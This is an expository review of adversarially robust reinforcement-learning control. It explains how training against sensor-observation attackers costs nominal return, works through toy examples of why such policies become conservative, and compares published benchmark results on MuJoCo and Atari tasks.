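# Conservatism and lost nominal return in adversarially robust control policies

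## What does a robust controller give up, and how is the loss measured?

An adversarially robust control policy is a rule for operating a machine that still works tolerably when someone tampers with the machine's sensor readings. Engineers usually obtain such policies through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Ordinary training uses clean readings, so a small but well-chosen error can wreck a policy that otherwise performs well. Robust training prepares the policy for such errors, but often makes it perform worse when nobody is tampering. The robust policy may then collect less reward than an ordinary one, move more slowly, or avoid manoeuvres that were safe. The shortfall in reward is called the nominal loss, and conservatism is the choice of safer, slower or lower-reward behaviour than the unattacked task calls for. Attacks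 are presumably rare, so a deployed controller would incur this loss during almost all of its working life.

### The control problem

For a car on a motorway, the state is everything about the traffic that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of the vehicles. The observation is what the car's sensors measure of that state. For the driving agent in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), the observation consists of the car's own speed and heading, plus the relative distance, orientation, speed and direction of the six nearest vehicles within 200 metres. An action is a command to steer, accelerate or brake. Each action brings a reward, which for this agent balances driving efficiency against safety. The policy, written π, is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the observation into an action or into a probability for each possible action.

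The return adds up the rewards over a whole drive. The standard definition, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out in their survey of the field, weights later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. When the observations are accurate, the expected total is the nominal return:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with each action aₜ drawn from π(·|sₜ).

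Here sₜ is the state at step t, R is the reward, and E is the average over the randomness in the traffic and the policy. The value function V(s) is the same expected total counted from state s onwards. It is high for a car with an empty lane ahead and low for a car closing fast on a stationary lorry. Training usually uses discounted totals, but published scores are mostly undiscounted sums of reward over one episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

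### An attacker between the sensors and the policy

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formulated the tampering problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, the form that most later work uses. A Markov decision process is the textbook model of control just described, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues add an attacker ν and, for every state s, a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may substitute for the true one. At each step the attacker picks a false observation ν(s) from B(s), and the policy draws its action from π(·|ν(s)). The next state then depends on that action and the true state s, which the attacker does not change. Their illustration is a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and drives into a wall.

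In most experiments B(s) contains every observation that differs from the true one by at most ε in each coordinate, where ε is the perturbation budget. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that most related research defines B(s) this way. If the car ahead is 30 metres away and the budget is 2 metres, the attacker can report any distance from 28 to 32 metres, and can choose a new one at every step. Other work called robust reinforcement learning studies a separate problem, in which the world itself changes, for instance the mass of a robot or the friction of the floor, while the policy still receives accurate observations.

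Write π∘ν for the policy π acting on the observations that ν supplies. The worst-case return is the lowest return that any allowed attacker can force:

min over ν of J(π∘ν), with ν(s) in B(s) for every s.

Robust training in its pure form looks for the policy that makes this minimum as large as possible:

max over π, min over ν, of J(π∘ν).

The max-min objective does not include the nominal return J(π). Zhang and colleagues also considered a stronger criterion, which requires a single policy to have the best worst-case value from every state, and proved that such an optimal robust policy need not exist.

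For a fixed policy, a worst attacker always exists, and finding it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's actions are false observations and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. On realistic tasks, researchers can only approximate the solution, so a published worst-case return is the return under the strongest attack tried, and the true figure may be lower. The difference can be large. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, attacked a standard policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy scored 7,117 without an attack. The strongest earlier attack cut the score to 489 by making the runner stop, and their own learned attacker cut it to −660 by making the runner go backwards. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained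 View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested each robust policy against 2,328 attackers on each task, where earlier evaluations had used between 30 and a few hundred.

### Three ways to train for robustness

The oldest of the three main families penalises changes of action. During training, the algorithm checks how far the policy's output could move if the observation shifted within B(s), and adds a proportional penalty. If the car brakes gently at a reported distance of 30 metres, it should brake about as gently at 29 or 31. Zhang and colleagues justified the penalty in 2020 with a theorem that the value an attacker can remove is at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that an allowed perturbation can cause. Andam and colleagues have since corrected the constant. The bound is more useful for guiding training than as a guarantee. With a discount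 factor of 0.99, the corrected constant is 20,000 times the largest single reward, but no attack could remove more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if every allowed perturbation moves the action probabilities by less than one per cent.

Smoothing a policy's outputs does not remove every weakness. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues built a small grid world in which the policy was an exact table rather than a neural network. An attacker that could misreport the agent's position by one cell still steered it into a trap repeatedly, because the shortest route ran too close to the traps. Their remedy, alternating training with a learned attacker, defines the second family. The algorithm trains the attacker against a frozen policy, then freezes the attacker and trains the policy on the falsified observations, and repeats, so each side faces an opponent that has adapted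 to it. Against a fixed attacker, the policy has only partial information about the true state and can use earlier readings to help infer it. They found that networks with a memory tended to be more robust. The main drawback is that the attacker needs its own experience of the task. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that this doubles the computation and data required.

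Liang and colleagues proposed the third family, which estimates worst-case value directly, without training an attacker. For each state, the algorithm works out which actions an attacker could induce by perturbing the observation within the budget. The usual value function scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of what the policy does next. The algorithm also learns a second value function, which assumes that the attacker will induce the worst action it can from the next step on. The policy learns to prefer actions that score well on both. For the car, following closely at speed has a high ordinary value but a poor worst-case value, because a slightly wrong distance reading could lead to late braking. On a simulated walker, Liang and colleagues reported 20 per cent more reward under the strongest attack than the best alternating method, with about half the training data.

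Later tests suggest that the worst-case value term is not a sufficient defence by itself. When Andam and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah policy with this term but without the penalty on action changes, it scored 5,666 unattacked and −89 under the worst of their attackers. With the penalty added, it scored 4,786 unattacked and 4,397 under the worst attacker. Liang and colleagues' full method also includes a penalty of this kind, so the result is not evidence against the full method.

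### Nominal loss

Let π₀ be a well-trained standard policy and πᵣ a robust one for the same task. The nominal loss, J(π₀) − J(πᵣ), is the difference between their returns when neither is attacked. Much of the literature instead reports J(π) − min over ν of J(π∘ν), which compares a single policy's return with and without the worst attack ν. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) calls the version for a single starting state the robustness gap. The theorem behind the action-change penalty bounds this gap but not the nominal loss. A policy can have a robustness gap of zero and still have a poor nominal return, for example if it always keeps a car parked.

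A policy can have a small robustness gap and still lose much of its nominal return. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments on HalfCheetah, the standard policy scored 7,117 unattacked and −660 at worst, while a policy trained with the action-change penalty scored 3,632 unattacked and 3,028 at worst. The penalty reduced the robustness gap from 7,777 points to 604, but it also caused a nominal loss of 3,485 points, about 49 per cent of the standard score. Andam and colleagues' main comparison includes eight robust training methods but no standard policy, so it can be used to calculate robustness gaps but not nominal loss.

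The definition specifies a "well-trained" baseline because a weak one makes the loss from robustness look too small. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body that is hard to train, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 a nominal return of 5,271 for the standard policy and 6,624 for a penalised one, a nominal loss of −1,353. Perhaps the penalty steadied the learning, but a better-tuned standard policy might also have closed the gap. The two scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

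How researchers choose which policy to publish also affects the figures. Reinforcement learning gives noticeably different policies from one training run to the next, so in 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each method and published the one with median robustness. Andam and colleagues shortlisted policies by nominal return, then published the most robust of these. Both procedures are defensible, but their nominal scores are not directly comparable.

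### What a score cannot show

A controller can score lower because it is conservative or because it is incompetent, and the two are easy to confuse. A car that stays behind a lorry it could safely overtake is conservative, while one that never learned to hold its lane is incompetent.

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot used in most of these studies, illustrates the difficulty. According to the documentation for *Hopper* in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test tasks, the robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for effort. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and normally ends early if the robot falls. A robot that stands still for the whole episode therefore earns about 1,000 points, the same as one that travels at 3 metres per second and falls after 250 steps.

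Published results contain this ambiguity. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested an older method that simply feeds attacked observations to the learner. One Hopper policy, trained with an attack at every step, scored 973 with no variation between episodes, compared with 3,302 for the standard policy. That score could have come from a robot that stood almost motionless for the full 1,000 steps or from one that set off and fell at the same point every time.

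With a different learning algorithm, the same robust training recipe produced Hopper policies that scored 174 and 6 without an attack, against 3,168 for standard training. A hopper that scores 6 has almost certainly fallen within its first few steps. Under the strongest attack, these two policies scored 42 and 4, while the standard policy scored 733. Because the training lowered worst-case return as well as nominal return, the loss of about 3,000 points should not be counted as a trade-off for robustness.

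Timid behaviour can arise without an attacker. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) varied the bonus for staying upright on a simulated walking task, with clean observations throughout. With no bonus the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step. *ClipUp* (2020) describes an earlier report of the same problem in two other standard tasks. The task's reward may therefore be part of the reason a robust policy stands still.

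Controllers with good scores can also behave differently from one another. Liang and colleagues compared two robust walkers that both earned high reward under attack. One lowered its body, while the other had learned to jump on one leg, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting to one attacker. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) make a related criticism of average accuracy for physical robots in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. Two controllers can have the same average accuracy but drive very differently if one makes isolated errors across many situations and the other makes most of its errors in one kind of situation.

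The score under attack has this defect too, because an attack can lower a car's reward just by making it drive slowly. The attacker in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore aims primarily to cause collisions and other safety-critical events, and lowering the reward is secondary.

Many papers leave out the measurements needed to tell the cases apart, though these are easy to collect. Current versions of Hopper already report separate reward terms for staying upright, forward speed and effort, which together with episode length distinguish a robot that stands from one that falls. For a car, the equivalents would be average speed, collisions per kilometre, and how often it declined a gap it could safely have taken.

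## Why does preparing for the worst case make a policy cautious?

The max-min objective leaves out nominal return, so training will sacrifice any amount of it for a small gain in the worst case. A problem with only one decision to make shows how much nominal return a policy can lose this way.

### A car and an obstacle

A car comes to an obstacle that blocks one side of the road. Each side is clear half the time, and a sensor indicates which one is clear. The reward is 10 for passing on the clear side, −10 for trying the blocked side, and 2 for stopping. An attacker can swap the two readings so that the sensor always indicates the wrong side.

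Suppose the policy trusts its reading with probability q and otherwise stops. Without an attack, its return is

10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q.

If the attacker swaps the readings, the car takes the blocked side whenever it drives, and the return is

−10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 12q.

The attacked return falls as q rises, so the max-min objective selects q = 0. The car then always stops and earns 2, whether or not anyone attacks. A car that relies completely on its sensor earns 10 when nobody attacks, so the nominal loss is 8 points.

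A more elaborate policy might sometimes drive to the side that the sensor reports as blocked, but it could not guarantee more than 2 either. Suppose the attacker tosses a fair coin and swaps the readings on heads. The readings then give no information about the obstacle, so driving to either side earns 0 on average. Stopping earns 2, so no policy can average more than 2. A policy's average is midway between its return with true readings and its return with swapped ones, so at least one of those returns must be 2 or less. Any chance of driving lowers the average below 2, so only a car that always stops guarantees 2.

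Stopping is the right answer to this threat, and better training would not recover the 8 points. But that depends on the odds and on assuming the worst-case attacker. If the left side were clear 90 per cent of the time, a car that ignored its sensor and always drove left would earn 8 whatever the attacker did. If the attacker instead swapped fewer than 40 per cent of the readings at random, a car that trusted its sensor would earn more on average than one that stopped.

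### One action for every state that looks alike

The car stops because its policy depends only on the reading, and the attacker can produce the same reading in two different states. The policy therefore responds to "left clear" the same way in both. This would do no harm if the same action were best in both states, but here the best actions are opposite, so the policy has to use one that is tolerable in either.

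Zhang and colleagues (2020) give a longer-running example with three states and two actions. In each state one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, and the attacker can report any state as any other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best standard policy has an expected return of 100, but the attacker can reduce it to 0. A policy that ignores its readings and acts at random has an expected return of 50 with or without the attack. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) use a one-step problem very similar to the obstacle example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no option to stop. They prove that no single policy can come within 0.25 of the best possible return both when the attacker swaps the readings and when he leaves them alone.

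A training algorithm can build in the compromise directly. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the rule

π(o) = the action a that maximises [ min over s in B(o) of Q(s, a) ].

Here o is the reading, B(o) is the set of true states that could have produced it, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In the obstacle example, driving left is worth 10 in one state and −10 in the other, and so is driving right. Stopping is worth 2 in both. The lowest values for driving left, driving right and stopping are −10, −10 and 2, so the rule selects stopping.

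The rule can be more cautious than the max-min objective. When the left side is clear 90 per cent of the time, the rule still selects stopping, because the minimum ignores how likely each state is. Stopping guarantees an average of 2, while another policy could guarantee 8. The attacker controls the reading but not the position of the obstacle, so the extra caution makes sense only if the designer wants a guarantee in each state separately.

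Ignoring earlier readings also makes a policy too cautious. If a car is 30 metres behind a lorry and the perturbation budget is 2 metres, the attacker can report a distance of 28 metres. A policy that allows for a 2-metre error must then prepare for 26. Sun and Zheng point out that the state the policy prepares for can differ from the true state by up to twice the budget. This is reasonable when the policy has only one reading, because the true distance could be 26 metres.

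Now suppose the previous reading was 31 metres, so the distance was between 29 and 33 metres, and the distance can change by at most half a metre between readings. It must now be between 28.5 and 33.5 metres. The new reading alone allows 26 to 30 metres, so the two readings together leave only 28.5 to 30. A policy that still prepares for 26 metres is more cautious than the threat requires.

Sun and Zheng tested how much this narrowing helps on a simulated grid where an agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb. Under a strong attack, the same trained agent averaged 176 points when it used its history to rule out states and −71 when it drew its candidate states from the whole region allowed by the latest reading. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of history, because the agent had trained only with the narrower sets of candidate states.

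### Pessimism that spreads backwards

Suppose the car faces three such obstacles in a row and continues to the next one whatever happens at each. At a junction before the first obstacle, it can instead take a detour with a certain return of 7. The direct road is worth 30 without an attack, but its worst-case value is only 6 because the car can guarantee no more than 2 at each obstacle. The max-min policy therefore takes the detour and gives up 23 points of nominal return, even if the car's readings at the junction are certain to be correct.

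The general form of this calculation is a recursion. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|o) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ],

where p is the probability of each next state s′. The value of the next state contains a minimum of its own, so every state's value includes the damage that the attacker could do at all later steps. On the road with three obstacles, the gap between the ordinary and the worst-case value is 8 points just before the last obstacle, 16 before the second and 24 at the entrance. The policy can therefore avoid a whole region although no single obstacle in it is worth such a long detour.

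*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this compounding as a problem for training too. If an attacker fully corrupts the agent's observations while it is on a narrow bridge, crossing becomes virtually impossible however long the agent trains, so a robust planner may avoid a goal on the far side.

If the algorithm computes the recursion exactly, the detour is the right response to an attacker who can strike at all three obstacles. Approximations can lower the values further. In the neural-network version of Sun and Zheng's method, the training target for an action is its reward plus the discounted value that the max-min rule gives for the next step. That value is a minimum over several candidate next states, so it can be lower than the value of the true next state. If the target is 1 point too low at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the errors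 accumulate to 100 points. An equal error everywhere would not change which action looks best, but the policy will avoid regions where the error is larger.

Sun and Zheng also prove an upper limit on the damage for a simpler version of their algorithm, assuming that rewards and transitions change gradually from one state to the next. The gap between the best unattacked value and the pessimistic policy's value under attack is at most

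(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² × Δ,

where Δ is proportional to the perturbation budget. The limit shrinks to zero with the budget, which is reassuring. At a discount factor of 0.99, however, the multiplier is 19,900, so the formula is too loose to predict the loss on a real task. It also combines the cost of caution with the harm done by the attack.

### An attacker who can strike at every step

The detour makes sense only if the attacker can swap readings repeatedly. If he can swap just one, a car that treats every reading as correct still passes at least two obstacles correctly and scores at least 10 points, compared with 7 for the detour. The nominal return of this car's policy is 30.

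Liu and colleagues give two reasons why real attackers usually fall short of the worst case. An attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly they can attack. The best attack is also hard to find, especially with limited computing power. A policy trained against an unrestricted attacker can therefore be too cautious for the attackers it actually faces, even if it is optimal for the threat it was trained on.

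Researchers encountered the same problem earlier in work on uncertain dynamics, where rewards and transition probabilities may be wrong. The usual model lets each state take its worst values independently of the others. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, warn that this can produce highly conservative solutions. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) makes the same criticism but adds that the assumption often keeps the calculation tractable, which helps explain why it is so common.

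In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) proposed capping the number of deviations. Their recursion tracks how many deviations the adversary has left. At each step, the adversary either uses one or leaves the system alone. When none are left, planning proceeds as if there were no adversary. A cap of zero gives ordinary planning, and a cap equal to the number of steps gives the usual worst case.

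A realistic cap on the number of deviations can be much lower than the number allowed in the usual worst case. Suppose that each of 1,000 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of a deviation. By Mannor and colleagues' theorem, the chance of no more than 21 deviations is at least 99 per cent, whereas an unrestricted adversary can cause a deviation at all 1,000 steps.

Mannor and colleagues simulated a shop that orders stock for 100 days. About ten customers came on a normal day, but on random days a rush brought twenty. A policy that allowed for roughly the expected number of rushes performed about as well as the best policy based on the true probability of a rush. Policies that planned for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse.

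The result is encouraging for sensor attacks but does not apply to them directly. The rushes came at random, while an attacker can save a few strikes for when they do the most harm. The shopkeeper also knows when a rush has happened and can reduce the count, but a car may never detect a false reading. The capped model is still used for uncertain dynamics, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) lists it among the alternatives to independent worst cases.

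### Penalties on sensitivity

A policy can also become cautious without meeting an attacker in training, if the algorithm penalises changes of action. For the obstacle, the policy's action probabilities after the two readings differ by q, by the measure that Zhang and colleagues' theorem uses. With a penalty of weight κ, training maximises

2 + 8q − κq.

When κ is below 8, the penalty has no effect on the policy, and the car always follows its sensor. When κ exceeds 8, the car always stops. This happens to be the max-min answer, but the calculation did not use the −10 for hitting the obstacle, because the penalty depends on how much the action changes, regardless of the consequences.

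On other tasks the two answers differ. Suppose a car must brake fully when the lorry ahead is closer than 20 metres, braking any earlier wastes time, and the attacker can shift the distance reading by up to 2 metres. The car is safe if it brakes fully at every reading below 22 metres and not at all above that. This abrupt switch is robust, but it incurs the largest possible penalty whenever the true distance is between 20 and 24 metres. If the penalty forces the braking to change by no more than 10 per cent per metre, a car that still brakes fully at 22 metres must start braking at 32, which is more cautious than the threat requires. If it starts later, it brakes too weakly when the lorry is close, which is dangerous.

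The theorem behind the penalty allows for such cases, because it does not show that large changes of action are harmful. To make the penalty practical, Zhang and colleagues replaced the theorem's maximum over states with a sum over all the states visited in training, so the penalty smooths the policy's responses at every one of those states. One of their two methods penalises an upper bound on the change of action instead of the change itself. If the bound is loose, the policy is penalised for shifts that no attacker could cause.

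### Telling the causes apart

The four causes can act together, and a nominal score does not show how much each contributes. But each should produce different results when an experimenter changes the training or the task.

| Cause | Where the loss should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| States that look alike | Near states that need different actions but can give the same reading; longer training does not remove it | A smaller budget, memory of earlier readings, or a sensor that the attacker cannot reach |
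| Pessimism that spreads backwards | Well before the danger, as a detour or a refusal to enter a region, even where the reading is not in doubt | A shorter planning horizon, or more accurate worst-case values |
| An attacker who can strike at every step | On long tasks, where the policy prepares for many failures in one episode | Training against fewer strikes, probably at the price of a lower return under constant attack |
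| Penalties on sensitivity | In weak or early responses, including places where no reading is ambiguous | A smaller penalty weight with the same budget |

A policy that ignores its observations may not look timid. In the video game Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, a standard agent scores 34 without an attack. Sun and Zheng found that one robustly trained agent, under heavy attack, moved forward all the time, which earns about 21. It scored 21.6 under each of three different attacks. Identical scores under different attacks suggest that the observations no longer affect the actions.

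Some losses fit none of the four causes. On the grid with the gold and the bomb, two robustly trained agents averaged 21 and −63 points without an attack, against 157 for a standard agent. The second wandered or reached the bomb instead of the gold. The standard agent also did better than both under every attack Sun and Zheng tried, so the robust agents lost nominal return without gaining any protection. Sun and Zheng suspect the causes were loose bounds on the network's outputs and a mismatch between training on true states and acting on perturbed ones.

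## How much nominal return do robust policies lose on standard benchmarks?

On the standard test tasks, robust training has reduced nominal return by between zero and about half, with the largest losses on HalfCheetah. On several other tasks, the robust policy matched or outscored the standard one. Some of this spread comes from differences between the tasks, and some from how researchers chose their baselines, attacks and training runs.

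### Tasks, budgets and algorithms

Most of the evidence comes from five simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. The policy observes numbers describing the robot's posture and movement, from 11 numbers for Hopper to 376 for Humanoid. Researchers divide each number by its standard deviation before applying the perturbation budget ε, so ε = 0.15 lets the attacker shift every reading by up to 0.15 standard deviations. In Atari video games, the policy observes the screen, and a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to one brightness level.

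The losses also depend on the learning algorithm. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns from fresh experience and then discards it. SAC (soft actor-critic) stores and reuses its experience, which usually gives higher scores from less data. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is an older algorithm that also reuses experience. DQN (deep Q-network) suits tasks with a short list of possible actions, such as the moves of a joystick.

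The table compares standard and robust policies from the same publication, trained with the same algorithm. A negative loss means the robust policy scored higher without an attack. The last column gives the lowest score under any attack tried. "Penalty" is the penalty on changes in action, "alternating" is training against a learned attacker, and "memory" means the network can use earlier readings.

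| Task and ε | Algorithm and robust method | Source | Nominal return, standard → robust | Nominal loss | Attacked return, standard → robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | PPO, penalty | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 7,117 → 3,632 | 3,485 (49%) | −660 → 3,028 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | PPO with memory, alternating and penalty | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 5,609 → 6,157 | −548 (−10%) | −886 → 4,806 |
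| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | PPO, worst-case value | Nakanishi and colleagues, 2025 | 5,917 → 4,388 | 1,529 (26%) | −128 → 1,566 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | SAC, virtual attacker and penalty | Nakanishi and colleagues, 2025 | 10,985 → 6,027 | 4,958 (45%) | −51 → 4,647 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | PPO, penalty | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 3,167 → 3,705 | −538 (−17%) | 636 → 1,076 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SAC, virtual attacker and penalty | Nakanishi and colleagues, 2025 | 3,199 → 3,297 | −98 (−3%) | 2,979 → 3,212 |
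| Walker2d, 0.05 | PPO, penalty | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 4,472 → 4,487 | −15 (0%) | 1,086 → 2,908 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | SAC, penalty | Nakanishi and colleagues, 2025 | 5,866 → 5,840 | 26 (0.4%) | 337 → 5,180 |
| Ant, 0.15 | PPO, penalty | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 5,687 → 4,292 | 1,395 (25%) | −872 → 2,511 |
| Ant, 0.15 | PPO with memory, alternating and penalty | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 5,696 → 5,359 | 337 (6%) | −513 → 3,765 |
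| Ant, 0.15 | SAC, virtual attacker and penalty | Nakanishi and colleagues, 2025 | 6,583 → 6,719 | −136 (−2%) | −1,953 → 2,757 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | PPO, penalty | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 5,271 → 6,624 | −1,353 (−26%) | 884 → 6,074 |
| Freeway, 1/255 | DQN, penalty | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 34 → 30 | 4 (12%) | 0 → 30 |
| Bank Heist, 1/255 | DQN, penalty | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 1,308 → 1,235 | 73 (6%) | 56 → 1,232 |

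### The first methods, 2020 to 2022

Before the penalty was introduced, researchers mostly trained an ordinary learner on attacked observations, which also lowered nominal return on tasks other than Hopper. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps, and the resulting Walker2d policy scored −11 without an attack, compared with 4,620 for the standard policy. On Bank Heist, similar training lowered the unattacked score by only 182 points from 1,308, but the agent scored 9 under attack. An older method by Fischer and colleagues, which trained the agent by imitation, kept most of its score under attack, but it earned only 239 points on Bank Heist without an attack, a loss of 82 per cent.

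The penalty did much better. On the game Pong, both the standard and the penalised agent won every point without an attack, and the penalised agent still did so under attack. Since both agents reached the maximum score, Pong can't be used to detect a small loss in nominal return.

Freeway is more informative because Zhang and colleagues calculated the penalty in two ways. When they searched for damaging perturbations, the agent scored 33.9 unattacked and 23.7 under attack. When they instead penalised an upper bound on the possible damage, it scored 30 in both conditions, and they could guarantee that no allowed perturbation would change any of its actions. The guarantee came with a loss of about 4 points in the unattacked score. A player that only moves forward earns about 21, so the agent was probably still responding to the traffic.

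Zhang and colleagues introduced alternating training in 2021. On HalfCheetah, combining it with a memory and the penalty produced a policy that scored 6,157 unattacked and 4,806 at worst. Both scores were better than with the penalty alone, so the 49 per cent loss in the first row of the table was not necessary for that level of robustness.

On Ant, alternating training with neither a memory nor the penalty gave the policy almost no protection. It reduced the nominal return by 14 per cent, from 5,687 to 4,894, and the policy still scored only 33 under the strongest attack.

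Oikarinen and colleagues proposed RADIAL in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2021). RADIAL also trains the policy to respond smoothly to small changes in its observations. Liang and colleagues introduced WocaR, a worst-case value method, in 2022. Nakanishi and colleagues retrained WocaR, but not RADIAL, for *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), and its results varied greatly between tasks. On Walker2d, WocaR scored 4,579 without an attack and 3,791 at worst under attack, both better than standard PPO. On Ant, its nominal return was only 2 per cent below standard PPO's, but its worst score under attack was −637, compared with −404 for standard PPO.

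### Results from 2025 and 2026

Robust training had mostly relied on PPO, partly because training the policy and attacker in turns is hard to combine with reused experience. A learned attacker adapts to one fixed policy, while an algorithm such as SAC changes its policy constantly. Nakanishi and colleagues avoided this problem by deriving the attacker from the policy's own value estimates, so it needs no separate experience. Their method has two versions, both labeled "virtual attacker" in the table. A gradient search finds the worst perturbation in the HalfCheetah and Hopper rows, and a small network supplies it in the Ant row.

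These results matter because SAC is a much stronger baseline than PPO. On HalfCheetah, standard SAC scored 10,985, while Nakanishi and colleagues' PPO policy scored 5,917. The four robust SAC policies in their main comparison on this task scored 32 to 46 per cent lower than standard SAC.

They also varied how much of the HalfCheetah training experience the attacker disturbed, while the policy's calculations always included an attacker. Disturbing more of the experience lowered the unattacked score and raised the worst-case score. With none of it disturbed, the policy scored 9,083 unattacked and 1,290 in the worst case. With half disturbed, it scored 7,782 and 2,660, and with all of it disturbed, 6,100 and 3,329.

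On Ant, training on disturbed experience did not lower the unattacked score. A policy trained with the penalty but no disturbed experience scored 6,062 unattacked and 40 under the worst attack. When the attacker disturbed half of the training experience, those scores rose to 6,719 and 2,757. The penalty also improved the unattacked score. Without it, the same method scored only 3,293 unattacked, so the agent had learned the task badly. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that a policy must already be fairly smooth before it can learn to withstand an attacker in a task with 111 readings.

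Andam and colleagues' 2026 comparison adds no nominal losses to the table, because it has no standard policy.

### The baseline can decide the answer

The virtual-attacker policy for HalfCheetah scored 6,027 without an attack, which is 4,958 points less than standard SAC and 110 more than standard PPO from the same experiments. Only the comparison with SAC isolates the effect of robust training, because the comparison with PPO also includes the benefit of a better learning algorithm.

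The apparent loss also depends on the baseline's network. On Walker2d, the alternating policy with memory and penalty that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2021 scored 3,842. A standard network without memory scored 4,472, so robust training appears to reduce the score by 14 per cent. A standard network with memory scored only 2,785, so against that baseline robust training appears to raise the score by 38 per cent. Neither comparison gives a trustworthy estimate of the loss, because the first doesn't match the networks and the second uses a poor baseline.

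Some of the largest published gains are also measured against weak baselines. In the 2020 experiments with DDPG, the penalty raised the nominal return on Walker2d from 1,870 to as much as 4,540, and on Ant from 1,487 to as much as 2,254. Standard PPO scored about 4,500 on Walker2d and 5,700 on Ant in the same group's work. The penalty evidently helped DDPG learn, but the results do not show that robust policies outperform good standard ones.

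The Humanoid gain is harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues used training settings that earlier researchers had tuned for standard PPO, and changed only the penalty and its weight. They also trained at least 15 policies of each kind and reported a consistent improvement on Humanoid, so a lucky run is an unlikely explanation. A different standard algorithm might still have done as well.

Another problem is that the methods were trained for different numbers of steps. On HalfCheetah, Nakanishi and colleagues gave standard PPO 5 million steps, alternating training 10 million and WocaR 2 million, following the original publications' settings where they could. WocaR's 26 per cent loss on that task may therefore be partly due to shorter training, although its performance may also have levelled off earlier.

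The weight of the penalty can matter more than the choice of method. The penalised Hopper policy in the table scored 3,705 without an attack. With the largest weight Zhang and colleagues tried, a similar policy scored 1,436. A paper that reports only one weight shows only one point on the trade-off between nominal return and robustness, and readers cannot tell how carefully that weight was chosen.

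### One policy from many runs

Each score in the MuJoCo tables comes from a single trained policy, usually chosen from many. Nakanishi and colleagues chose the median of eight runs and averaged its return over 20 episodes. Each score from 2021 was based on 21 runs and 50 episodes.

Reporting the median run keeps researchers from publishing only their best one, but it hides failures. On Ant, Nakanishi and colleagues found that typically two runs in eight settled on a poor way of moving. When a strong attacker disturbed all of the training experience from the start, three in eight did. The extra failure barely changes the median of eight runs, but it would matter a great deal to an engineer who can train only once. When they instead strengthened the attacker gradually, all eight runs learned reliably and the median policy scored 6,420 unattacked.

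Choosing which run to report by its robustness can also distort the measured loss in nominal return. The standard policy with median robustness may not have the median nominal return, since the two scores can vary independently between runs. A fairer estimate would subtract the average nominal return of all the robust runs from that of all the standard runs.

The "±" beside a published score usually gives the spread between episodes of the chosen policy and leaves out the variation between training runs. Standard SAC on Ant scored 6,583 ± 1,852 over 20 episodes, so the standard error of its average is about 414 points for that one policy alone. The robust policy's advantage of 136 points is well within that error, so the Ant row for SAC is best read as showing no measurable loss.

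### Weak attacks mislead in both directions

A weak attack can hide the robustness a policy gained in exchange for lower nominal return. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues attacked their HalfCheetah policies with an older method that follows the gradient of a learned value function. The standard policy scored 5,761 under this attack and the penalised one 3,589. That result alone would suggest that robust training had no benefit. The learned attacker reversed the ranking, as the first row of the table shows.

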